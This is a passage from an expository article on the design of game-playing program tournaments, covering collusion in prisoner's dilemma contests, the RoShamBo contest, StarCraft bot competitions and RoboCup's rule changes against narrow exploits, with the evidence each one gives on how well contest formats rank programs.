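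The winning leader played Tit for Tat against outsiders, so it played them no better than Tit for Tat did. In the Southampton team's own tests, with 18 standard opponents and a one-in-ten chance of a mistake, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.568 points a move, compared with 2.103 for ordinary Tit for Tat. With only two helpers, the team still won 86% of those tournaments.

Slany and Kienreich had also entered colluding programs, including an army of more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich calculated that another 100 helpers would have raised their own leader from 96,291 points to 196,291, while the Southampton winner would have risen only to 137,057, so a colluding team could beat another by having more members.

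### Rules against collusion

In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. This made the teams more equal, but more of them colluded than before. In the league without mistakes, three of the colluding teams had programs in the top four.

Rogers and colleagues report that earlier work had found elimination formats moderately effective against helpers when programs made no mistakes. A helper that gives its points away should drop out early in such a format. When programs did make mistakes, however, helpers usually ranked just below their leader, because they could recognise one another and keep cooperating, while honest programs often fell into long rounds of retaliation.

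The elimination rule also mattered. In the noisy tests, a team of five won 96% of ordinary round robins. When the lowest scorer in each new round robin dropped out, much as in an instant run-off, the team won 55% of the time. Part of that drop was luck, since each removal depended on a single noisy round. When the lowest scorer over all rounds so far dropped out instead, the team won every time, because honest programs left first and the helpers became a larger share of the field.

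Allowing only one program per team is meant to stop teams from entering several programs that collude. The organisers ran a league with this rule in 2005, but the rule works only if they know who is behind each entry. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich had submitted two colluding programs under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing. Detecting collusion from the moves alone is also hard. Slany and Kienreich suspected that some of the lowest-scoring programs in the 2005 single-entry league were helping the winner. They then found that the same programs had similarly helped their own second-placed entry, and concluded that the help was probably accidental. They also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

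Excluding matches between teammates would be less effective than a single-entry rule. The leader would lose the 1,000 points it gets from each helper, but the helpers would still hold every outsider to about 200 points a match. Organisers would have to discard all of the helpers' matches to remove the whole advantage.

### The RoShamBo contest

Discounting matches between teammates works better in rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum. A helper program can still lose to its teammate on purpose, but it can lower a rival's score only by beating that rival. The computer scientist Darse Billings had such a rule in 1999, when he organised a contest for programs playing the game, also called RoShamBo. Billings (1999) told entrants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* that they could submit more than one program only if the programs were independent. If he suspected that one was losing to another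 on purpose, he would keep only the last entry or count their match as a draw.

Playing rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, is an equilibrium strategy, with an expected score of zero against any opponent. Billings didn't allow it as an entry, and told people they shouldn't want to enter it anyway because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". The game is zero-sum, like two-player poker, so the average score is also zero. To score above average, a program has to win points from other entrants.

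The field included a standard set of predictable programs, which Billings called "dummy bots", so that there would be points to earn. Random play breaks even against a program that always plays rock, while a program that detects the pattern can win nearly every turn. Billings planned two rankings, one by total score, to reward programs that were good at detecting and exploiting weaker ones, and one by run-off. Computer poker later used both ranking methods for much the same reason.

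Even random play, supposedly unbeatable, was safe only if opponents could not predict its moves. One entrant, Tim Dierks, wrote a program that worked out the state of the contest's random-number generator and predicted every move of the random player, scoring 100% against it. Billings praised the program but kept it out of the official event, and said he might replace the generator.

Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, won the contest. It looked for earlier moments in the match that resembled the current one and predicted that the opponent would do the same thing again. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* gives an example in which the latest six moves have appeared before, followed by scissors. The obvious reply is rock, but an opponent that predicts rock will play paper, so the program could play scissors instead. If the opponent predicts scissors, it will play rock, so the program could play paper.

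That gives three ways to use one prediction. Iocaine Powder had three more, based on what the opponent might predict about Iocaine Powder's moves, and it used whichever approach had been working. It could therefore exploit a simple pattern without always falling into an opponent's trap.

According to a contest report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), Iocaine Powder won all 25 runs of the open competition and came first in all six sets of 25 runs in the "Best of the Best" competition. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* reports that the second competition ranked programs by matches won. So one program won under both rules, whereas in poker the two prizes often went to different programs. Rewarding programs for exploiting weak entrants did not favour a specialist here, because the program that exploited them best also played best against strong opponents.

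Success against one field of opponents was still a poor predictor of success against the next. Jason Hutchens told the other entrants that his program, MegaHAL, scored on average 17.5 times as much as the second-best program in his own tests, but it finished third in the contest. Iocaine Powder itself came third the following year, behind two programs that had not been among the leaders in 1999, according to *Roshambo*, a summary by the International Computer Games Association.

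## StarCraft bot tournaments

Programs have competed at the video game *StarCraft: Brood War* every year since 2010, and many have entered several times. Their results show how narrow strategies fared as the opponents changed.

In StarCraft, two players collect resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Both act at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with different units. Throughout the game, they must divide their resources between workers, which bring in more resources later, and soldiers.

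A *rush* puts nearly everything into an attack at the start of the game. In the fastest version, the "4-pool", a Zerg player stops making workers and saves 200 minerals for the building that produces zerglings, which are small, fast soldiers. The player then sends the zerglings straight at the opponent. An opponent with no soldiers yet can lose within minutes. If the attack fails, the rusher has almost no economy left and usually loses.

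### Three contests

Programs called bots play StarCraft through BWAPI, a software interface that appeared in 2009. In *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, Čertický, Churchill and colleagues compare the three main annual contests. Two are named after the academic conferences that host them: AIIDE (Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment) and CIG (Computational Intelligence in Games, now the Conference on Games, or CoG). The third, SSCAIT (Student StarCraft AI Tournament), began as part of a university course in Bratislava and later admitted anyone.

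By 2017 the three had quite different formats:

| | AIIDE 2017 | CIG 2017 | SSCAIT 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 28 | 20 | 78 |
| Schedule | Round robin | Round robin | Round robin, then a bracket for the top 16 |
| Round-robin games per pair | 110 | 125 | 2 |
| Round-robin games in total | 41,580 | 23,750 | 6,006 |
| Winner | ZZZKBot | ZZZKBot | CherryPi |

AIIDE and CIG ran many games at once, at far above normal speed. SSCAIT streamed its games live, one at a time, so each pair of bots could play only two.

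### From a bracket to a round robin

The first AIIDE contest, in 2010, was a double-elimination bracket with random pairings and best-of-five matches. The organiser, Ben Weber, started every game by hand on two laptops, which limited the main event to about 60 games. Some people complained that the results depended too much on lucky pairings. David Churchill and Michael Buro took over in 2011 with software that could schedule and run games automatically. It played 2,340 games in about the same time, 30 for each pair of bots, and the contest has been a round robin ever since.

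Overmind, from the University of California, Berkeley, won the 2010 bracket. It defended its base while it saved up for mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit, then used them to wear its opponents down. It did not return in 2011. According to *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* (Churchill, 2016), the team said that rushes by all three races easily beat the bot. The team also did not want to publish the bot's code, which AIIDE had begun to require. The first champion had a serious weakness that its few matches in the bracket had not exposed. Overmind might have won a round robin too if few bots in the 2010 field could rush well.

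The 2011 round robin removed the luck of the draw, but its top three bots beat each other in a cycle. Skynet won 26 of its 30 games against UAlbertaBot, Churchill's own entry. UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against Aiur, and Aiur won 19 of 30 against Skynet. The first two results are clear, but the third could be luck, since Aiur would win 19 or more of 30 games against an equally good bot about one time in ten.

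### Winning by beating weak bots

The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition ranks bots by overall win rate. In 2015, UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against each of its 21 rivals but came fourth. The competition's report (2015) lists the top four as tscmoo (88.5%), ZZZKBot (87.8%), Overkill (80.7%) and UAlbertaBot (80.2%). An instant run-off using the same results would have put UAlbertaBot first, because that method always picks an entrant that beats every rival.

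UAlbertaBot lost games to weak bots because the game assigned it a race at random. It beat some of them with two of the three races but not with the third, so it won only about two thirds of those games. It was still partly a specialist, because before the contest Churchill tailored its build orders (the sequence in which a player makes buildings and units) to known rivals. For example, UAlbertaBot prepared anti-aircraft units against Ximp, which always built the same late-game flying ships. Churchill called this a gamble because any of those rivals might have changed its strategy, though most did not.

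CIG's organisers tried to reduce the reward for beating weak bots. In 2016 they split the entrants at random into two groups, and each group played a round robin. The top half of each group went on to a final round robin. Before the final, the organisers deleted everything the bots had learned. They borrowed the format from a simulated car-racing contest with a qualifying stage and a main race.

The organisers dropped the split a year later because entrants did not seem to have changed their strategies for it and it seemed to have little effect on the results. This was a single trial, and Čertický and colleagues do not compare the results with a one-stage ranking of the same bots. The small effect is still plausible, because removing the weaker half of the field hurts a bot that only beats weak opponents, but the successful rush bots of that period also beat many strong ones. The organisers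 then considered a Swiss system.

In 2015 CIG also allowed one author to submit several bots, which raised the same worry about collusion as the prisoner's dilemma contests. The organisers detected no collusion. AIIDE allows only one entry per author or institution.

### Hidden maps

AIIDE published its ten maps months in advance, as human tournaments often do. CIG kept its maps secret until 2016 to encourage bots that could play on any map. Because of this, Churchill's team had to replace a few hand-written instructions about where to put buildings on the AIIDE maps with general methods in 2011.

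Results on hidden and public maps hardly differed. In 2014, CIG and AIIDE took place two weeks apart with many identical entries. CIG used 20 hidden maps and AIIDE used ten public ones, but the top four were the same, in the same order. In 2015 the top three were the same, with the first two places swapped. CIG's organisers found that entrants usually made little use of map knowledge, and they have announced the maps in advance since 2016.

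The hidden maps were mostly not very unusual, however. CIG chose them from maps that people already played on. Its first attempt at a contest, in 2010, had used custom-made maps, and these crashed the terrain-analysis software that many bots relied on. The failures were so frequent that the organisers could not name a winner. Hiding a familiar kind of map tests whether a bot has memorised particular locations, which few had. An unfamiliar kind of map can reveal much more basic problems. (Contests in microRTS, a simpler strategy game for researchers, have also used hidden maps.)

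AIIDE provided another test in 2023, when it kept five maps from earlier years and drew five at random from a large pool. Jay Scott (2023), who wrote the bot Steamhammer, published each bot's results by map in *AIIDE 2023*. BananaBrain, the winner, had an average win rate of about 85% on the old maps and 84% on the new ones. Stardust, which came second, averaged about 82% on the old maps and 85% on the new ones. Three bots that the organisers had carried over from earlier contests did about as well on the new maps as on the old ones.

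Results varied widely by map, on old maps as well as new ones. Stardust won 52% of its games against BananaBrain, but 14% on Destination and 86% on Polaris Rhapsody, both old maps. McRave beat Microwave in at least 93% of games on nine of the ten maps and in 7% on the tenth. Each single-map figure comes from only 29 games, but luck cannot explain gaps that large. Scott called Stardust "a brittle bot, strong but not resilient" and suggested that it struggled on Destination because twin bridges there make a base easy to defend. Averaging over ten maps hides such a weakness almost completely. A contest on two or three maps would have either exposed the weakness or rewarded the bot despite it, depending on which maps the organisers chose.

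### Learning from earlier games

In 2012 AIIDE gave each bot a folder for saved files, so that bots could keep records of their opponents. This change affected the results more than hidden maps did. In each round, every pair of bots plays once on the same map. The server makes the new files available only after the round ends, so no bot gains from playing its games early.

Most learning bots used the files to choose among strategies that their authors had written in advance. In 2012 UAlbertaBot had three attacks and chose between them with a formula called UCB1. In its usual form, the formula gives each strategy a score of

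wins / n + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is how often the bot has tried that strategy against this opponent and N is the total number of games against it. The bot plays whichever strategy has the highest score. The second term is large for strategies with few trials, so the bot keeps returning to them in case early losses were bad luck. Suppose it has won 42 of 60 games with its best attack and 5 of 15 with each of the other two. The best attack scores 1.09 and the others score 1.11, so the next game goes to one of the weak attacks.

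UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% early in the 2012 contest to 68.6% at the end. But two of its three attacks were poor, and it lost games testing them. According to Churchill, it would have finished second if it had used its usual rush every time. At CIG that year, where the saved files did not work properly, it used only that rush and came second.

Other bots gained more from learning. In 2015 Aiur's win rate rose from 63% to 73% between rounds 20 and 90. In the second half of the contest, Overkill passed UAlbertaBot, which was not learning that year. Tournament length therefore affected who won. If the 2015 contest had stopped after as many games as the 2014 one, first and second place would have been reversed, and so would third and fourth.

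Learning also has limits. In 2023, Microwave's records of its last 200 games against BananaBrain showed 60 different openings and a 4% win rate. No method of choosing among those openings could help much, because none of them worked well. When both bots learn, a good choice may not stay good. Scott wrote that Dragon's records showed it and Steamhammer "dueling". Dragon discovered that Steamhammer was vulnerable to a late worker attack, Steamhammer found an answer, and Dragon then looked for a weakness in that answer.

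### The rush bot that won in 2017

ZZZKBot, by the software engineer Chris Coxe, first appeared in 2015 and played the same 4-pool rush in every game. It won CIG that year with an 81% win rate and came second at AIIDE, where its games averaged six and a half minutes, compared with more than fourteen for the whole field. The usual defence is to pull workers off their jobs to fight, which few bots could do. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016), a report by CIG's organisers, describes ZZZKBot as a script with no AI in it. It concludes that surprise mattered a great deal, because bots were bad at changing their strategies and could lose to the same trick repeatedly.

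AIIDE's 2015 report predicted that ZZZKBot's rush would do worse the next year because everyone now knew about it, and AIIDE published the bot's code. But ZZZKBot came second again in 2016 and won both AIIDE and CIG in 2017.

Part of the reason may be that many bots shared code. By 2017 more than ten were based on UAlbertaBot, which Churchill had designed to be easy to modify. A weakness in shared code could appear in several entrants, and in a round robin a rush bot that exploited it would gain wins against each of them. None of the contest reports tested this explanation.

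ZZZKBot had also changed. By 2017 it had four rushes: the 4-pool and three others that used faster zerglings, ground units called hydralisks, or mutalisks. It chose among them using its record against each opponent. The AIIDE contest was very close:

| Bot | Win rate | Learned between games |
|---|---|---|
| ZZZKBot | 83.11% | Yes |
| PurpleWave | 82.35% | Yes |
| Iron | 81.52% | No |
| cpac | 71.01% | No |

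Iron, the previous year's winner, began every game with the same build order and tried to react to what it saw. It led for most of the contest, but its win rate slowly fell as its opponents learned to beat it. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave overtook it near round 85 of 110, so Iron would have kept its title if the contest had ended at round 80. If ZZZKBot and Iron were level at round 85, ZZZKBot must have won about seven percentage points more of its games than Iron over the last 25 rounds.

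*2017 Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017) shows a cycle of wins that runs through all of the top ten bots, in which the seventh-place bot, McRave, beat ZZZKBot. A ten-bot cycle needs only one upset, since each bot could beat the one ranked just below it and the tenth could beat the first. The 2017 cycle contained four results in which the lower-ranked bot won.

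ZZZKBot adapted in the sense that it chose among four rushes based on experience, and its results improved. But its range was still narrow, because all four plans relied on a single base and an early attack, with little to follow if the attack failed. The description of ZZZKBot in Churchill and Kelly's slides, apparently in Coxe's own words, calls it "a cheesy N-trick pony" ("cheesy" is players' slang for a cheap surprise attack) and says its only strength was that many existing bots were vulnerable to such attacks.

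The format also made this sort of learning unusually valuable. ZZZKBot played each opponent 110 times and could identify which one it was facing, so a few losses while it tried its options mattered little. Its record against one bot was little help against an unfamiliar one, and if it had played each opponent only once, it would have had no record to use.

The bot's later results suggest that its strategy was narrow. AIIDE re-entered the old version in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 it could still learn over about 100 games against each opponent, but it did not make the top five, even though fifth place required only a 52% win rate. Some of the drop from its earlier 83% came from a smaller and stronger field, but choosing among the same rushes was also not enough once more opponents could survive them.

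### A second chance in the SSCAIT bracket

SSCAIT's round robin gave bots only two games against each opponent, but in the 2017/18 event the top 16 also played a double-elimination bracket with matches of up to seven games. CherryPi, by Facebook's AI research group, lost 0–3 to KillerBot, by Marian Devecka, and dropped into the losers' bracket. It won every match there, then beat KillerBot 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues say that CherryPi exploited its experience from the two bots' earlier games.

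A different bracket could easily have produced another champion. Under the single elimination that SSCAIT had used in earlier years, CherryPi's first defeat would have ended its tournament. Strict double elimination would have favoured KillerBot, which finished second after losing only one match. This follows from the match count. If CherryPi had lost once and every other bot twice, the event would have needed 31 matches, but it had 30. Over their two matches, KillerBot won five games and CherryPi four.

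Nine games are too few to show which bot was better. CherryPi may have learned something useful, or the two bots may have been fairly even and the result partly luck. Between games, CherryPi chose its strategy from a fixed list, using the same formula that UAlbertaBot had used in 2012, and in the final it could use what it had learned.

### Whether rushes improved the other bots

The strongest defence of these contests is that a narrow strategy did not keep winning for long without changes, because each success gave rivals a reason to counter it. UAlbertaBot won AIIDE in 2013 by rushing every opponent except Skynet, for which it had a separate surprise attack. In 2014 several bots had strategies designed to beat it, and others had better early defences, such as LetaBot, which could wall off its base with buildings to block early attacks. AIIDE re-entered the 2013 version of UAlbertaBot unchanged,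 and it came seventh.

ZZZKBot's rushes put similar pressure on other bots. According to Čertický and colleagues, expert players felt that bots were gradually moving towards a more standard style. Early bots often had little more than one plan, such as a rush, while newer ones also had tactics for the middle and late game. This impression was not based on measurement, but it fits the results of old bots that AIIDE re-entered as benchmarks, which did worse each year.

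But good results against a changing field of bots did not make a bot good against people. In 2015 Djem5, a leading Russian player, beat tscmoo, ZZZKBot and UAlbertaBot without losing a game. Djem5 saw ZZZKBot's zerglings coming in the first game and stopped them with defensive towers. ZZZKBot tried the same attack in the second game and lost the same way. AIIDE's report noted that these matches were a little unfair to the bots, because their authors had designed them for thousands of games. An occasional loss matters little in a long round robin, so authors could take risks they might have avoided in a best-of-three.

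After the 2017 CIG contest, Sejong University in South Korea had three people each play one game against each of three bots: ZZZKBot, tscmoo and MJBot, the last of which was designed to play against people. A professional, Byung-Gu Song, beat all three bots. An intermediate player lost to all three. A novice lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo, and beat MJBot only because a bug stopped it from finishing the game. So ZZZKBot's rushes could beat inexperienced people as well as bots, but they failed against someone who knew how to respond.

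Most bots chose a plan at the start of a game and followed it to the end, even when the opponent did something unexpected. This was their main weakness, and learning between games did not fix it. In one match against a human, the player noticed that the bot's units would chase a single zergling and used it to lead them around the map until the real army was ready. Unlike that player, bots mostly adjusted only after a game, by recording a loss and choosing a different plan for the next one.

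### Contests since 2018

The top of the AIIDE ranking looked quite different in 2019 than in 2017. Bruce Nielsen's Locutus won with 90.24%, ahead of PurpleWave with 88.89%. In *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results*, Churchill and Kelly (2019) quote Nielsen's description of a bot that mostly built a strong economy and used basic units, but also had some surprise openings. They explain that strategies can form a cycle in which rushing beats expanding (building a second base early), expanding beats defending, and defending beats rushing, but they found no real cycle in 2019.

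The organisers also compared these bots with AlphaStar, the program Google DeepMind had built for the sequel, *StarCraft II*. They focused mainly on money, noting that DeepMind's losses in 2018 were about twice their own university's annual budget.

Stardust won 95.63% of its games in the 2021 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, according to the official results. It won at least 84% of its games against every opponent and between 90% and 98% on each map, so the choice of aggregation rule or maps could not have affected first place much.

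Over the next two years BananaBrain, by Johan de Jong, caught up. CoG StarCraft AI Competition's *2022 Result* (2022) lists BananaBrain first, PurpleWave second and Stardust third, and BananaBrain also won AIIDE that year. In 2023 only nine bots entered AIIDE, and the top two were very close:

| Opponent | BananaBrain's win rate | Stardust's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The other of the two | 48% | 52% |
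| PurpleWave | 58% | 55% |
| Steamhammer | 97% | 92% |
| McRave | 86% | 95% |
| Microwave | 95% | 90% |
| Dragon | 94% | 92% |
| UAlbertaBot | 99% | 91% |
| InfestedArtosis | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 84.54% | 83.43% |

Stardust won more than half its games against every opponent but came second. UAlbertaBot had come fourth in 2015 with the same kind of record. An instant run-off would have put Stardust first, but it won only 52% of its 290 games against BananaBrain, the winner. That is about 151 to 139, and two equal bots would finish at least that far apart about half the time. BananaBrain also won more consistently from map to map, so in this case ranking by overall win rate put the less brittle bot first.

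Learning again affected the rankings. Stardust's win rate fell gradually after round 50, and BananaBrain passed it around round 145 of 290. The lowest-ranked bot, InfestedArtosis, improved more than any other after round 100. Its learning system only chose from short lists of options for its opening, its mix of units and whether to build one kind of defence.

The mix of entrants affected the lower places as well. UAlbertaBot fell from 43.90% in 2022 to 30.45% in 2023, mainly, according to Scott, because it had fewer weak bots to beat. His own bot's record shows a similar effect across contests. According to Scott's *tournament history*, Steamhammer won 66% of its games at SSCAIT in 2021, against a large mixed field, and 50% at AIIDE. It lost every game in AIST, a small knockout event for elite bots. The three versions differed, but Scott called the AIST version the best so far.

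The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition has kept the main parts of its format. Its *Tournament Rules* (2025) specify a round robin with as many rounds as possible, let bots keep saved files between rounds, require published code, and limit each author or institution to one entry. The field has stayed small, with ten bots in 2024 and eleven in 2025. Steamhammer came sixth both times, winning about half its games. SSCAIT was still running in December 2022, the date of the last event in Scott's list, which now describes the tournament in the past tense.

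The contest returned in 2026, and authors now have much more help with programming. On the page for his entry, *Steamhammer* (2026), Scott reports that a version of the bot that plays a random race had lost rating points on an online ladder even though it played better than before. Other bots had improved rapidly in recent months, and Scott expected that AI coding was the reason. Even so, other bots had weaknesses to exploit. Scott wrote that Steamhammer's handling of carriers, a powerful flying unit, had improved "from absurd to poor", which was still good enough to beat most bots.

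## RoboCup robot soccer

The main StarCraft tournament has kept most of its format since 2011 and left entrants to counter narrow strategies. By contrast, the organisers of RoboCup, an annual robotics competition that began in 1997, change the rules regularly and have sometimes written a rule to stop one team's trick.

RoboCup's organisers also have a long-term reason to change the rules. They want a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050 under official FIFA rules. Early robots could not cope with anything like a real match, so the organisers began with simplified conditions and have gradually removed the simplifications.

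Soccer is the largest part of RoboCup, which also has contests for household, rescue and factory robots. In the 2D simulation league, programs play on a flat pitch with eleven simulated players a side and choose actions such as dashing, turning and kicking. In the 3D simulation league, they control every joint of a simulated humanoid. The small-size and middle-size leagues use wheeled robots. Two more leagues, which merged in 2026, used real humanoids. In one of them, the Standard Platform League, every team had the same unmodified robot, the 57 cm Nao, so teams competed mainly on software.

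### Removing shortcuts

Robots originally had a lot of help finding their way around the pitch. RoboCup's *Sony Four Legged Robot Football League Rule Book* (2004), written for robot dogs, includes beacons that served as landmarks. By 2013, both goals were the same colour in the Standard Platform League, which had succeeded the robot dog league. Robots could no longer tell the two ends apart by looking at a goal, so teams had to work on keeping track of their robots' positions, according to RoboCup's *Standard Platform League*.

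White goals followed in 2015 and a realistic-looking ball in 2016. The draft rules for 2025 specify white goals, white lines and a black-and-white ball, and recommend placing pitches near windows, where the light changes during the day (RoboCup, 2024). A program that finds objects by their colour would work poorly under these conditions. The pitch has also changed from carpet in 2013 to artificial turf, which makes a walk tuned to a smooth floor less useful.

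Some evidence suggests that robots had relied on the old colours. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, note that many robots had trouble working out where they were, especially after the goals turned white. But the organisers have kept some protections, such as telling teams in the 2025 draft not to wear jerseys with large pictures of the ball.

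Another shortcut was to rely on the referee's computer, which sends the robots wireless messages about the state of the game. Under the 2025 draft, the referee starts play with a whistle, and the computer's message arrives 15 seconds later. Before a kick-off, the referee raises both arms to tell the robots to walk to their positions. In the top division, the message comes 45 seconds after this gesture, which is also the most time the robots get to walk, so a robot that waits for the message may miss the whole period. Robots cannot learn the timing either, because the referee first waits a random 10 to 120 seconds. Robots without the new skill can still play, but they start late.

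### Kick-offs and the long kick

In the 3D league, UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas team, advanced greatly in 2011 with a walk developed by machine learning. *UT Austin Villa Team Makes Two Wins in 2014 RoboCup* (Norman, 2014) reports that the team made another large advance in 2014 by learning a kick in a similar way. The longest kick travelled up to 20 metres on a 30-metre pitch, so a robot could score from the centre spot. Because a kick-off could not go directly into the goal, one robot touched the ball lightly and another took the shot.

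The organisers worried that matches would turn into kick-off contests. In 2015 they introduced a rule that the ball must first touch an opponent, or a teammate outside the centre circle. Programs could also place a player at an exact spot behind the ball before a kick-off and then perform a fixed kick without looking. The organisers added random errors to the placement, so the player had to find the ball first.

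UT Austin Villa replaced the direct shot with passing routines. Usually, the kicker passed to a teammate waiting on one side, who ran forward and shot. MacAlpine, Hanna and colleagues (2015), in *UT Austin Villa*, played 1,000 games against each of four opponents, with and without these set plays, and measured how often a kick-off led to a goal within 30 seconds:

| Opponent | With set plays | Without set plays |
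|---|---|---|
| FUT-K | 54.2% | 2.7% |
| UT Austin Villa's own program | 47.1% | 0.2% |
| FC Portugal | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| BahiaRT | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The rule ended the direct shot, but within a year the same team was scoring from about half its kick-offs against two of these opponents. The new routines involved passing, which is closer to real football, but they were still a narrow tactic. They gained little or nothing against FC Portugal and BahiaRT, which spread their players across the pitch at kick-offs and left little space to receive a pass. UT Austin Villa did not depend on the routines, since it beat FUT-K by an average of 2.1 goals with them and 1.5 without them.

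Kick-off tactics remained useful for years. In 2021, 38% of FC Portugal's goals at RoboCup came from a move in which a player sprinted at the ball from kick-off. The team finished sixth. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) say in *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* that the team had good individual skills but lacked cohesion.

### The dribble that nobody could stop

FC Portugal rewrote its program after 2021 and won in 2022 with the help of a new dribble. A player kept the ball between its feet as it ran, so opponents could hardly reach it without committing a foul. Even the goalkeeper could run past the whole opposing team and score. According to *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), the team considered the dribble unstoppable and limited its use to keep the competition interesting. In the first rounds, players used it only in defence, to bring the ball to midfield.

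The organisers responded in 2023 by making it a holding foul for a player to keep the ball within 12 cm for more than five seconds. The rule made the dribble unusable, along with a separate skill for pushing through close encounters. FC Portugal had time to retrain only the dribble but won again. Although the original dribble depended heavily on the old rules, the team had enough other strengths to win without it.

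One rule was not enough, so RoboCup (2025) changed the limits to prevent players from dribbling while holding the ball even when no opponent was near. The current rules (RoboCup, 2026) set the distance at 20 cm and allow a player to hold the ball for five seconds or carry it one metre, whichever comes first. Goalkeepers get ten seconds in their own penalty area. The limits apply if any opponent is within 50 metres, which is almost always true on a pitch 55 metres long. The rules also ban "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation". This lets the organisers act against a new trick before they have written a specific rule, but someone has to decide which behaviour is unnatural.

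RoboCup's rule changes mostly test whether a team's programmers can adapt. Organisers publish the new rules before the event, and teams retrain or rewrite their programs to fit. A program that would fail under an unexpected change can still win if the team has enough time to revise it. A held-out test measures more directly whether the program itself is brittle.

### Comparing formats over thousands of games

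Rule changes also affected the schedule. In 2012 the top eight teams in the 2D league played 20 games, in a group stage followed by semi-finals and play-offs. In 2013 the top eight played 16 games in a double-elimination bracket, two of them to settle lower places. Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation leagues*, tested how well each format ranked the teams.

They used the teams' own programs to play about 1,000 games between each of the 28 possible pairs, for both years' fields, and treated the resulting round-robin order as the true ranking. To compare it with the official ranking, they took the number of places by which each team had moved and added these up:

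distance = |r₁ − s₁| + |r₂ − s₂| + … + |r₈ − s₈|

where r and s are a team's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings have a distance of 0. With eight teams, completely reversed rankings have a distance of 32, and a random order averages 21.

The distance between the official 2012 ranking and the long round robin ranking was 12, more than half of what a random order would be expected to give. Yushan came third in the long round robin but had officially finished seventh. The 2013 distance was also 12, or 10 under a different points system for the long round robin.

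Budden and colleagues proposed a format with 32 games: a single round robin, then a final between the top two and play-offs for the other places. They estimated that its distance would have been 4 in 2012 and 6 or 4 in 2013. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of 75% and 67%, but these figures imply 67% for 2012 and 50% or 60% for 2013.)

The estimates are probably too favourable. Some pairs of teams had never met in the official tournaments, so Budden and colleagues used average scores from the long round robin for 10 of the 28 pairings in 2012 and 13 in 2013. This made the new ranking more likely to agree with the ranking they compared it with. In a second test, which avoided this problem, they simulated 10,000 tournaments under each format by drawing results at random from the long round robin. The proposed format came closest to the true ranking, followed by the 2012 format and then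 double elimination.

The formats fall in the same order by number of games, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the schedule itself. *RoboCup Simulation Leagues* (Budden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes the proposed format more cautiously, as the one that best limits errors in the time available at the event.

The 2012 table in Budden and colleagues' paper contains no cycles, although they suggest that cycles make rankings unstable. In the long round robin, each team had a winning record against every team below it. That year's errors must therefore have come from luck and from who happened to play whom, which StarCraft entrants also complained about. The 2013 table does contain a cycle, in which Yushan beat Oxsy, Oxsy beat Cyrus and Cyrus beat Yushan. Each pair played about 1,000 games, so the cycle is unlikely to be due to chance.

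The study's findings also depend on using a round robin as the standard. Helios won the 2012 tournament, but WrightEagle came first in the long round robin. The two teams averaged 2.3 goals each in their games against each other, and WrightEagle finished ahead mostly because it took more points from two mid-ranked teams, Marlik and Gliders. The study shows which formats best reproduce a round-robin ranking, but it cannot show whether that ranking overrates teams that are good at beating weaker ones.

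### Playing with strangers

A normal RoboCup team can rely on private signals and rehearsed moves because the same people program all its players. In 2013 three leagues introduced *drop-in* games, in which each side combines players from different teams. Organisers announce the line-ups shortly before the game and ask entrants not to coordinate in advance. (Melting Pot, a test suite for learning programs, later used unfamiliar partners in a similar way.)

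The largest change in ranking came in the 2D league, where WrightEagle won the main competition but came seventh of nine in the drop-in games. Because the drop-in event had only seven games, MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014), in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, replayed it over 4,200 games, using every possible combination of teams. WrightEagle came last, and the sides it played on lost by an average of 6.2 goals. With its own full team, it beat UT Austin Villa by an average of 6.5 goals.

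MacAlpine and colleagues treat WrightEagle as an outlier and do not explain its result. Among the other teams, those that did well in normal matches tended to do better in drop-in games too. The replay also showed how unreliable the original event was, since AUTMasterminds finished last in the seven official games but third over the 4,200 replayed games.

Doing well in these games did not always require teamwork. In a 630-game replay of the 3D drop-in event, UT Austin Villa's player had an average goal difference of 0.78, while a version that dribbled but never kicked averaged 1.37. The player was probably more skilled than most of its teammates, so passing to them made the side worse. Ranking players by goal difference therefore rewarded this player for keeping the ball, although the contest was meant to encourage cooperation.

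### Judging teamwork

The Standard Platform League used human judges partly for this reason and partly because each robot played only about six to eight games a year, which made results a poor guide to any one robot's contribution. Participation grew from six teams in 2013 to more than twenty in 2014 and 2015, when the league made the contest compulsory.

The 2013 score combined a robot's average goal difference with marks out of ten from three judges. In 2014, judges awarded points for specific actions, such as a good pass, and took points away for pushing a teammate. In 2015, points for wins and draws replaced goal difference, and the judges' marks counted twice as much as results.

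The organisers struggled to balance the two measures. In 2013 they wanted to give them equal weight, but the goal-difference scores ranged from about −11 to 10 while the judges' averages ranged only from 3.4 to 6.7, so goal difference had much more influence. In 2014 they put both on a scale from 0 to 100, with the worst robot at 0. One robot missed most of its games, and the judges' mark for it was so low that 21 of the 23 robots scored above 54 from the judges, which again reduced the judges' influence. In 2015 the judges had more influence than intended, and the HULKs team finished sixth despite having the second-best results.

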